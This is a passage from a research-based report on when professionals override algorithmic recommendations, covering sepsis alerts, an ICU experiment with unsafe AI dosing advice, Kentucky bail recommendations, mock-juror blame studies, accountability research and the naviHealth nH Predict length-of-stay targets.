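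Trained models can do better, but sepsis is still uncommon among the patients they screen. A study released in 2021 followed a machine-learning tool at five hospitals over two years. Of 469,419 hospital visits, 2.1 per cent involved sepsis, and the tool identified 82 per cent of those cases. Suppose a tool with that detection rate also raised a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 172 and wrongly flag about 490, so nearly three in four alerts would be false. Clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated 89 per cent of the tool's actual alerts, so they had not learned to ignore them. Clinicians can evaluate an alert and still disagree with it, so a hospital that wants careful judgment should probably track how often they evaluate alerts more closely than how often they agree with them.

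Nurses are often the first to see how many alerts are false. EHRIntelligence reports that the University of Michigan paused alerts from a sepsis model in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said excessive alerts were causing fatigue. The hospital treated their complaints as evidence about the software. Telling them to comply would have kept adherence figures up without making the alerts more accurate.

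Nurses may also notice things that the model and the doctor don't. In *Detecting sepsis*, nurses suspected infection earlier in patients who later moved to intensive care, probably because nurses spend more time at the bedside and see small changes before the vital signs shift. A nurse's worry about a patient is private information until she tells someone or enters it in the record.

A response to a sepsis alert can depend on both a nurse's and a doctor's judgment. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study conducted with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the treatment process. If a nurse dismisses an alert and the doctor, relying on the nurse, does nothing, the record may show that the doctor failed to comply. A nurse who fears discipline might pass on an alert she believes is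 false, which leaves the doctor with less information than if the nurse had felt free to dismiss it. Compliance also measures only whether staff followed the process, which may have been wrong for a particular patient.

### Doctors given unsafe advice

To measure how often clinicians follow bad advice, researchers need to know which advice is bad. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote the advice themselves for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They ran the experiment at Imperial College London with funding from the University of York. The mock intensive care ward had a mannequin as the patient, working monitors, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse.

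Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each examined six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose an hourly dose of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. They had heard that the system had performed well on past data but was untested on current patients. They could revise their own doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's dose automatically.

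Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who already had high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels, according to a 2024 companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

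| AI's advice | Number of decisions | Doctor stopped it | Doctor let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% | 17% (wrong adherence) |
| Safe | 152 | 29% (wrong override) | 71% |

The doctors caught 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. That figure probably overstates their individual judgment, since some of the doctors who asked had not decided to stop the dose. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent, but the two groups stopped unsafe advice about equally often.

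The 29 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. "Safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and nobody knows the best dose of these drugs for a particular patient with sepsis. A doctor who stopped a safe recommendation and gave a slightly different dose may have done no harm, whereas letting an unsafe dose through could have killed a real patient.

Stopping the AI is also not the same as being unaffected by it. Festor and colleagues measured the advice's influence by how far each doctor moved towards it:

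influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose).

An influence score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. That is worrying because the same score means a bigger change when the advice is extreme. Suppose a doctor with a score of 0.2 first chooses 100 millilitres of fluid an hour. Advice to give 150 would move her to 110, but advice to give 500 would move her to 180. She could reject the unsafe dose and still give too much fluid.

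Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the 38 doctors looked; they did not work for the rest. These doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look more at the AI's explanations, or check the chart and monitor again. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose. The on-screen explanations did not obviously help them spot the errors.

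Once the doctors had decided, they rarely gave way to another person. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded 5 per cent of the time. This is reassuring when the doctor is right, but the experiment included no cases where the nurse was right and the doctor wrong, so it can't show whether the doctors were standing by good judgment or were just stubborn.

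These rates would also differ in a hospital. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, so about 59 per cent of the doctors' stops were correct. If only 5 per cent were unsafe and the doctors behaved in the same way, the figure would fall to 13 per cent. Those stops would still do more good than harm if letting an unsafe dose through were ten times as harmful as needlessly stopping a safe one, since the break-even point would be one correct stop in eleven. If only 1 per cent were unsafe, fewer than 3 per cent of stops would be correct, and the doctors would need to be more selective. In practice, they might also become less watchful, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when their AI was more accurate.

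The errors in the experiment were easier to catch because the doctors had no time limit, chose a dose before seeing the AI's, and faced unsafe advice that was extreme by design. A radiologist who sees the software's marks on a scan before forming her own view has no earlier answer to compare them with. A language model could give a wrong diagnosis with a fluent, plausible argument, which may be harder to reject than a number that is far too high. The 17 per cent rate at which doctors wrongly followed the AI's advice is therefore a poor guide to either situation, where the rate could be much higher.

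The doctors also risked nothing by stopping the AI. No patient could die, and no manager would later ask why they had rejected a system that had performed well on past data. A doctor who expects a malpractice judgment to depend on whether she ignored the AI's advice might accept more of it, including some of the unsafe doses that these doctors stopped.

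## Experiments on who is blamed

A doctor who doubts a dose recommended by software may accept it because she fears a lawsuit. She is guessing that other people would blame her less for following the software, and more for overriding it if the patient died. Some researchers look for signs of this expectation in professionals' decisions. Others describe a bad outcome to mock jurors or members of the public and ask how much the professional is to blame.

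### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Courts usually introduce risk scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed judges' decisions. Albright found an exception in Kentucky, and in the April 2025 version of her paper she estimates the effect of the recommendations alone.

From March 2011, the state gave each defendant up to 24 points using a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, on matters such as pending cases and missed court dates. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. On 8 June 2011, a new law began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk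 defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted judges to waive money bail much more often. Judges had been waiving it in only 32 per cent of cases, although about 90 per cent of cases fell into the low and moderate groups.

Albright's first design, difference-in-differences, measures how much more often judges waived money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law, and subtracts any change for high-risk defendants. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants equally, such as crowded jails. Across about 131,000 cases up to June 2013, the rate rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent.

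Her second design compares defendants on either side of the cutoff at 14 points. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, judges waived money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cutoff than just above it. Part of that gap existed before the recommendations, because the label changes from "moderate" to "high" at the same cutoff and defendants just above it more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the pre-law gap of 6.5 percentage points leaves 6.2, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent rate just above the cutoff.

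The figure of 6.2 points may still be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often they had already done so by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The change in level made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Judges starting to consider the risk level in the other 20 per cent could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

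| Defendants compared | Rise in decisions without money bail | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 15 points, from 31% | About 50% |
| Near the high-risk cutoff, unadjusted | 6.2 points, from 16% | About 40% |
| Near the high-risk cutoff, adjusted | 4.6 to 6.2 points, from 16% | 30–40% |
| Obviously low risk | About 15 points, from 66% | 22% |

The 50 per cent and 30–40 per cent figures describe different groups of defendants, so the difference between them does not reflect only the correction. The paper's March 2024 version gave 50 per cent for marginal cases, and McKay (2025) still uses that figure in *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

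The last row of the table is a separate check, covering people accused of misdemeanours (minor crimes) who scored no points. A judge who already knows that a defendant has no record and faces a minor charge learns almost nothing from the words "low risk". If the recommendation had worked only by informing judges about risk, it should have made little difference to these defendants, but judges waived money bail for them much more often too.

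### Why cover is an inference

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the state's advice can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant commits a crime. In the penalty model, the earlier penalties were 1 for a wrongful detention and 3 for a failed release. Lowering the second penalty to 2 would raise a judge's threshold for detention from 25 to 33 per cent, so the judge would release more people without having learned anything new about them.

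However, the court records do not measure blame or show what the judges were thinking. The evidence weighs against the explanation that the recommendations told judges something about risk, but several others remain. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or the law may have convinced them that courts used money bail too often. Some may have wanted to avoid the small trouble of giving a reason. All of these would also have changed decisions about obviously low-risk defendants. Albright wrote of "reputational cover" in March 2024 and of reduced liability in April 2025. A newer abstract from Albright mentions only a change in the cost of certain decisions, and this broader wording fits the evidence better.

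Judges remained willing to override the recommendation, whatever it did to their incentives, and still required money bail from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law advised against it. The effect on who stayed in jail was even smaller. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent, whereas full adherence would have raised it by 37 points. Part of the difference may be that some defendants whom judges now released without money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

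Elections offer a more direct test, because judges face more public blame before a vote, while defendants pose no greater risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, published in 2024, reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges seem to have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from blame, but they may instead have been trying to seem tough, which would have led them to detain more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation.

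### Detention officers and tennis umpires

Kentucky's recommendations encouraged leniency. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release from the recommendations its risk-assessment tool could make, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Releases then fell from around 10 to around 5 per cent of decisions.

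After the tool could no longer recommend release for anyone, officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to override the tool and release someone. The records therefore show an actual consequence of overriding, which the Kentucky records do not. An officer who expects a reversal has little reason to spend time on the case for release. But the agency wanted more detention, and it also made the tool refer far fewer cases to supervisors, so the fall in releases can't be attributed to the missing recommendation alone. Officers and supervisors may both have been carrying out a policy they would have followed without the software.

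Tennis makes it easier to measure how officials respond to the threat of a public reversal. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares line calls from before and after tournaments began letting players challenge them in 2006. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, reconstructs where the ball landed, and a stadium screen shows everyone the result. Although the software overrules the person here, rather than the reverse, the case is still informative because the cameras record every ball, challenged or not, and umpires have no private information about where it landed. Almost every disagreement between an umpire and Hawk-Eye is therefore the umpire's mistake.

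The comparison covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from before players could challenge calls. Once challenges were allowed, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25 per cent. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 percentage points.

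Wrongly calling a ball out during a rally is more awkward to correct than wrongly calling it in. Reversing a wrong "in" call settles who won the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials seem to have shifted towards wrongly calling balls in, which causes less trouble when a machine exposes the mistake but isn't always less harmful. On serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, the total error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, although accuracy over all calls within 100 millimetres did not get worse.

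Officials were also 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it upheld one. Almog and colleagues cannot tell whether embarrassment, learning or a wish to avoid another dispute caused this. Tournaments also did not adopt challenges at random. At the events with data from both periods, the overall shift towards "in" calls was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

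### What mock jurors think of doctors and auditors

Studies of professionals' behaviour can suggest that they fear blame, but testing whether that fear is realistic requires studying the people who would blame them. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a treatment and the doctor's decision then harmed the patient. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

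When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of her. One simple reading is that participants valued providing standard care and following the software about equally. A doctor who accepted advice to give standard care did both, and one who rejected it did neither. A doctor who received non-standard advice could do only one.

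On this reading, following the software's advice gives a doctor some protection from blame for an unusual treatment, and an override is riskiest for the doctor when it also departs from normal practice. This is discouraging for broken-leg cases, where something unusual about the patient is the reason to depart from both the advice and normal practice. But because every doctor in the experiment used AI, the results can't show whether accepting the advice lowered blame or rejecting it raised blame.

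In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for malpractice after missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, in some the AI had found it, and in others no AI was used. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the following shares of participants who held the radiologist liable.

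| What the radiologist missed | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI fared about as well as one who had worked without AI, so agreeing with the AI gave little or no protection from blame. Disagreeing with it did expose the radiologist to more blame. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein observes that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

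Differences of this size between individuals could matter a great deal in court. Suppose 12 jurors vote independently and a simple majority decides. The plaintiff wins about 39 per cent of the time if each juror has a 50 per cent chance of finding the radiologist liable, and about 92 per cent of the time if that chance is 72.9 per cent. Real jurors discuss the case, and many courts require more than a simple majority, so the calculation only illustrates how group decisions can magnify a change in individual opinions.

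Some of the extra blame may be reasonable. If the AI found the bleed, it must have been detectable on the scan, which is fair evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen it. That evidence is weaker the more often the AI raises false alarms, and a juror who hears only about the one case cannot know how often it does. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* likewise reports that participants judged radiologists less harshly when told the AI's error rates.

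Yet this information may not excuse the radiologist. A 50 per cent chance of a brain bleed would be a strong reason to look again, since missing one does far more harm than a second look. The radiologist's own reading should lower that chance, but perhaps not by enough to justify dismissing the alarm. Because bleeds are rare, an alarm that is right half the time is highly informative, but participants may have taken "wrong half the time" to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss.

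Jordan Lowe, Philip Reckers and Stacey Whitecotton reported in 2002 that jurors held auditors who had relied on a highly reliable decision aid less responsible for a failed audit than auditors who had overridden it. As with the radiologists' error rates, the tool's known reliability affected how much an override counted against the auditor.

Professionals can also lose respect by using software at all. In experiments that Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow published in 2007, people rated a doctor who used a computer diagnostic aid as less capable than one who made the diagnosis unaided. In a 2013 follow-up, a doctor who consulted a human colleague did not lose respect in the same way. These ratings concern ability, not liability for an injury, so they don't contradict the jury studies. A doctor might therefore follow the software to protect herself in court but, to protect her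 reputation, hide that she used it.

Professionals seem to anticipate this. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments from 2025. In one, people disregarded AI recommendations because of how following them would look, even when others' opinions had no effect on their pay. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

### When the public blames a judge

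The results for public officials are different. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. In the first study, 2,765 Americans each read one of seven versions. The judge decided either alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. When she had advice, she either followed a recommendation for probation or overrode one for prison. Participants rated how much they blamed her on a scale from 1 to 10.

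The researchers expected blame to fall when the judge followed the algorithm and rise when she overrode it. Blame was higher in both cases than for a judge who decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale when she followed the algorithm and about 6 per cent when she overrode it. The two figures did not differ significantly, and advice from a probation officer produced similar results. The effects were small and did not change whether people would vote for the judge. A second study, with 1,423 people in March 2022, found no significant difference in blame between a judge who decided alone, one who followed the algorithm and one who overrode it.

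Blame also varied with how much participants trusted experts. Those with the most trust blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those with the least when she overrode the algorithm, and somewhat less when she followed it. An override might therefore damage a judge's reputation with some voters and improve it with others. Hospital boards and medical tribunals probably trust experts more than most people do, so the average member of the public may be a poor guide to the risk for a professional who answers to them.

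The second study also suggests why following the advice didn't protect the judge from blame. Participants who read that she had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think she should have relied more on her own judgment, and those who thought so blamed her more. Ozer and colleagues treat this explanation cautiously because other differences between participants can easily distort the results of the statistical method behind it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support. Its 7,651 participants rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration, and keeping a human in charge of the final decision helped to close the gap in perceived fairness between algorithms and human judges. A judge who seems to have surrendered that authority might lose this benefit, though perceived fairness is not the same as blame.

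Several differences could explain why overriding hurt the radiologists but not the judge. The AI in the radiology study found something already on the scan, so its success was evidence that the radiologist had been careless. The algorithm in the bail-like case only forecast what a person might do, and a tragic outcome doesn't prove that the forecast was sound. People may also expect more independent judgment from a judge than from a radiologist. Finally, one study asked participants whether the radiologist was liable, while the other asked how much blame the judge deserved.

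The judge's case also covered only one kind of mistake, a release that went wrong. The results might differ if the judge instead sent a man to prison for months despite a recommendation of probation, but nobody could know for certain that he would have stayed sober on probation.

These results also do not refute Albright's explanation for Kentucky. Judges act on the blame they expect, which may be greater than the blame the public would assign. They may also worry less about the average voter than about a prosecutor, a newspaper or a rival candidate who could use one bad release against them. If judges overestimate the danger of overriding, telling them so might reduce the penalty they expect without any change in the rules, though none of these experiments tested this.

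### Accountability for process and for outcomes

If people blame professionals both for ignoring software and for relying on it, evidence of careful thought may protect them better than either choice. Bernstein and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026, using a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors took part, in two groups. Nearly 75 per cent of one group thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent of the other group when she had reviewed it twice. Penn State notes that the team had used the same case in earlier work.

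The second look made no difference to the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. The jurors were giving credit for the effort, and some of that credit is deserved, since outcomes are partly luck and a second look would catch some errors in other patients. But a hospital might then require double readings mainly to impress juries, which would delay other patients' results. AJMC (2026) cautions that responses to a hypothetical case may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist whose AI had also missed the bleed.

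Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must explain how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they are judged by the result. Process accountability is closer to the definition of a justified override, because both depend on whether the decision was sound given what the person knew. Early experiments also suggested that it improved thinking. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who had to explain their procedure made better-calibrated judgments, while accountability for results tended to make judgments worse.

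Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of such experiments that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. An organisation that asks for reasons only when someone overrides the software reveals which answer it prefers, so its staff may learn to agree with the software instead of thinking harder about the case.

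Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people using an automated aid in a flight-simulation task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. In Robert Ashton's 1990 experiment, auditors predicted bond ratings, some with the help of a simple formula. Having to justify their answers improved the accuracy of the unaided auditors but not of those with the formula, who could have done well by following it. Having to justify decisions can evidently prevent blind adherence or encourage needless overrides, depending on whether the tool or the person is more likely to be wrong.

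In three studies from 2011, Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people could consider each piece of information separately and add the pieces up. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one fact depended on another. People who must explain themselves tend to look for a rule they can state, which helps only with the first kind of task. A broken leg belongs to the second kind because it makes everything else in the file irrelevant. It is easy to explain, but a nurse who recognises an unusual combination of small changes in a patient may be right without being able to say exactly why.

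Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. Forecasters accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. Those accountable for process shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group.

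The forecasters had an advantage that most professionals lack, because the organisers scored every forecast against a correct answer. Luck therefore evened out, and no type of mistake stayed hidden. A bail judge's mistaken detentions do stay hidden, so holding her accountable for results would push her towards detention, whatever the software recommended.

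## Surveys, interviews and case reports from workplaces

In experiments, researchers choose what people are accountable for, but in a workplace accountability depends on performance targets, who has to approve an override and what a manager asks afterwards. Decision records rarely contain this information, so the main sources are employees' accounts, internal documents obtained by journalists, and studies based on interviews or observation at work.

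### The naviHealth target

Ross and Herman (2023) give the most detailed account of a company counting overrides against its staff. In four articles for the health news outlet STAT, they used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe the methods of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. The subsidiary manages rehabilitation after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's insurance for older and disabled people.

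When a patient enters a nursing home for rehabilitation, a naviHealth case manager, often a nurse or therapist, answers questions about the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and abilities, such as how much trouble they have eating with a spoon. The nH Predict algorithm compares the answers with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how long the stay will last. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it estimated 17 days.

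That figure is a prediction, but naviHealth made it close to a recommendation by telling case managers to aim for it. They had to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1 per cent in 2023. The limit applied to the patients' combined days, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 1 per cent limit allowed them no more than 101.

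Using a total allows one patient's extra days to be offset by another's early departure, but the margin is small. For 27 patients with 17 predicted days each, the total is 459 days, and a 1 per cent margin is less than five days. A nursing-home association told the US Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. Keeping this patient in rehabilitation for those extra days would have used more than three times the margin for all 27.

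The 2023 total also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon had to return to hospital. If the company counted these at their actual length, a patient who relapsed on day 5 of a predicted 17 would have improved the case manager's figures, giving her 12 extra days to use for other patients.

A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. Suppose also that she handles 40 new patients a month, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, and that every patient leaves exactly when he should. She would still miss the target this often:

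| Target | In a single month | Over a whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 34% | 8% |
| Within 1% | 45% | 32% |

The 8 days are an assumption, but any realistic variation has a similar effect. Tightening the target therefore exposed many more case managers to criticism for how fast patients healed. They could not control that, but they could ask for fewer extensions.

There were reasons to limit nursing home stays. The homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. A case manager who extended every stay out of sympathy would waste money and might not help her patients. A target for the average stay could restrain her without dictating any single decision, though it would need a margin to allow for chance and for unusually sick patients.

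### What happened to staff who asked for more time

Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers wanted to know why a patient had stayed past the predicted date, and raised the possibility of retraining for employees who repeatedly sought longer stays. Three former case managers said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

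This resembles the fixed penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which can deter even someone who is certain she is right. The naviHealth version differed slightly because the first few extra days fitted within the margin, so the penalty for an extension depended on how the case manager's other patients were doing. A patient with the same needs might get an extension only in a month when those other patients were doing well.

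Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, was the only one of the three to give her name. The company dismissed her in 2023 after putting her on a performance plan. She said she had missed several targets, including the one for length of stay, and had filed documents late because she had too many patients. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show what would have happened to someone who missed only the length-of-stay target.

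Lynch also said that a supervisor criticised her because too many of her patients had appealed against the end of their funding. An appeal goes to an outside reviewer, who can catch a mistaken decision. Counting appeals against case managers gives them a reason to discourage patients from appealing. A naviHealth spokesperson said the company asked about appeals only to identify unsolved problems.

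A training document gave case managers a reply to use if a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people and adjusted for severity, and then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is reasonable in a supposed broken-leg case, and the spokesperson said it was meant to draw out evidence, but it helps only if somebody with authority listens to the answer. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer was not necessarily reading everything the case managers wrote. A senior manager later told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its reviewers to read the whole file.

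Several former employees said the algorithm was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to its use as a deadline. Their account suggests that a company could keep such a tool without using it as a deadline, though none of them could judge how accurate the predictions were.

The target also can't explain every decision that matched the algorithm. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or use the toilet alone. A judge later ordered it to pay for more than three weeks of further treatment. The target did not ensure adherence either, since the case managers in one 2023 presentation met it early in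 the year but were missing it by summer.

### UnitedHealth's denial

UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides who gets coverage. It told STAT that physicians make every decision to refuse care, using Medicare's criteria, and that it did not encourage employees to use a tool to deny care. The company said the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. It also said that supervisors looked into the reasons when a case manager missed the target, and that they did not apply the target to individual patients.

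According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company employs about 2,000 case managers, called care coordinators, and 122 physicians. The company says a coordinator may approve more care but may not refuse it. If she can't tell whether a patient qualifies, she passes the case to a physician, who reviews it and decides.

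On paper, this arrangement favours patients, because one coordinator can extend a stay but only a physician can end the funding. But the former case managers said that the physicians also had the final say on extensions and usually refused them.

Even if the company's description is right, a target could affect coverage. A coordinator who approves five more days uses up part of her margin, while one who refers the case to a physician does not have to approve anything. The target would then influence which patients reached a physician, even though the algorithm refused nobody and every refusal carried a physician's name. Finding out whether staff were free to override the software therefore takes more than asking whether it "decides" coverage.

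The internal documents are strong evidence that the target existed, and UnitedHealth does not dispute it. The evidence that managers enforced it harshly is weaker, because it comes mainly from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous, out of a very large workforce. People who leave a job unhappily are more likely to talk to a reporter, and those still employed may have good reasons not to. The former employees' accounts agree with one another and with some internal messages, so at least some managers probably behaved as described. The evidence does not show how many did, or how many patients lost care they should have had.

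### The lawsuit

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, shortly after STAT reported the 1 per cent target. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the algorithm. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had promised its members that clinical staff and physicians would decide their insurance claims, and the families say it used the algorithm instead.

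In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and physicians (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth started using the nH Predict software in July 2019, so the documents should show whether the incentives changed with it. They also cover everyone in these jobs, not only those who chose to speak. The order does not settle whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

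It also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The insurer introduced the new contractor and the new algorithm at the same time, so either could have caused the increase. The 3 and 1 per cent targets came later, so they can't have started it.

A more famous figure from the case is the algorithm's supposed 90 per cent error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary by a critic of the industry, traces it to the complaint, which says that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can learn almost nothing from those 20 appeals about the other 9,980 patients,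 who could include many who were too ill to appeal and many who had no case. This is a version of the selective labels problem, since denials are checked only if someone challenges them.

By early October 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer on 1 September and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies every allegation that it does not expressly accept. The court has not yet ruled on whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, and its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) also denies using nH Predict to refuse coverage. naviHealth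 was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### Overrides that need someone's approval

An organisation can discourage overrides without setting a target by making staff ask permission, as naviHealth also did with its fixed rules on who could enter rehabilitation. Until November 2023, its frontline clinicians could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents, or for people whose dementia affected how much therapy could help them. They had to send these requests to a physician, and one current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that the physicians refused nearly all of them. The company said it referred such cases because they were complex, and that it did not know its denial rates.

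In November 2023, managers told the clinicians to use more discretion. The company said an internal review had found that many of these cases did not need a physician. If so, the approval step had been taking physicians' time for decisions a nurse or therapist could have made.

Hospital nurses have described a similar obstacle with sepsis alerts, many of which are false. In June 2023, Lisa Bannon of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an alert had warned Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can produce similar readings. The hospital's rules required a blood test after an alert. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood, which carried a small risk of infection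 and added to the patient's bill, and he turned out not to have sepsis.

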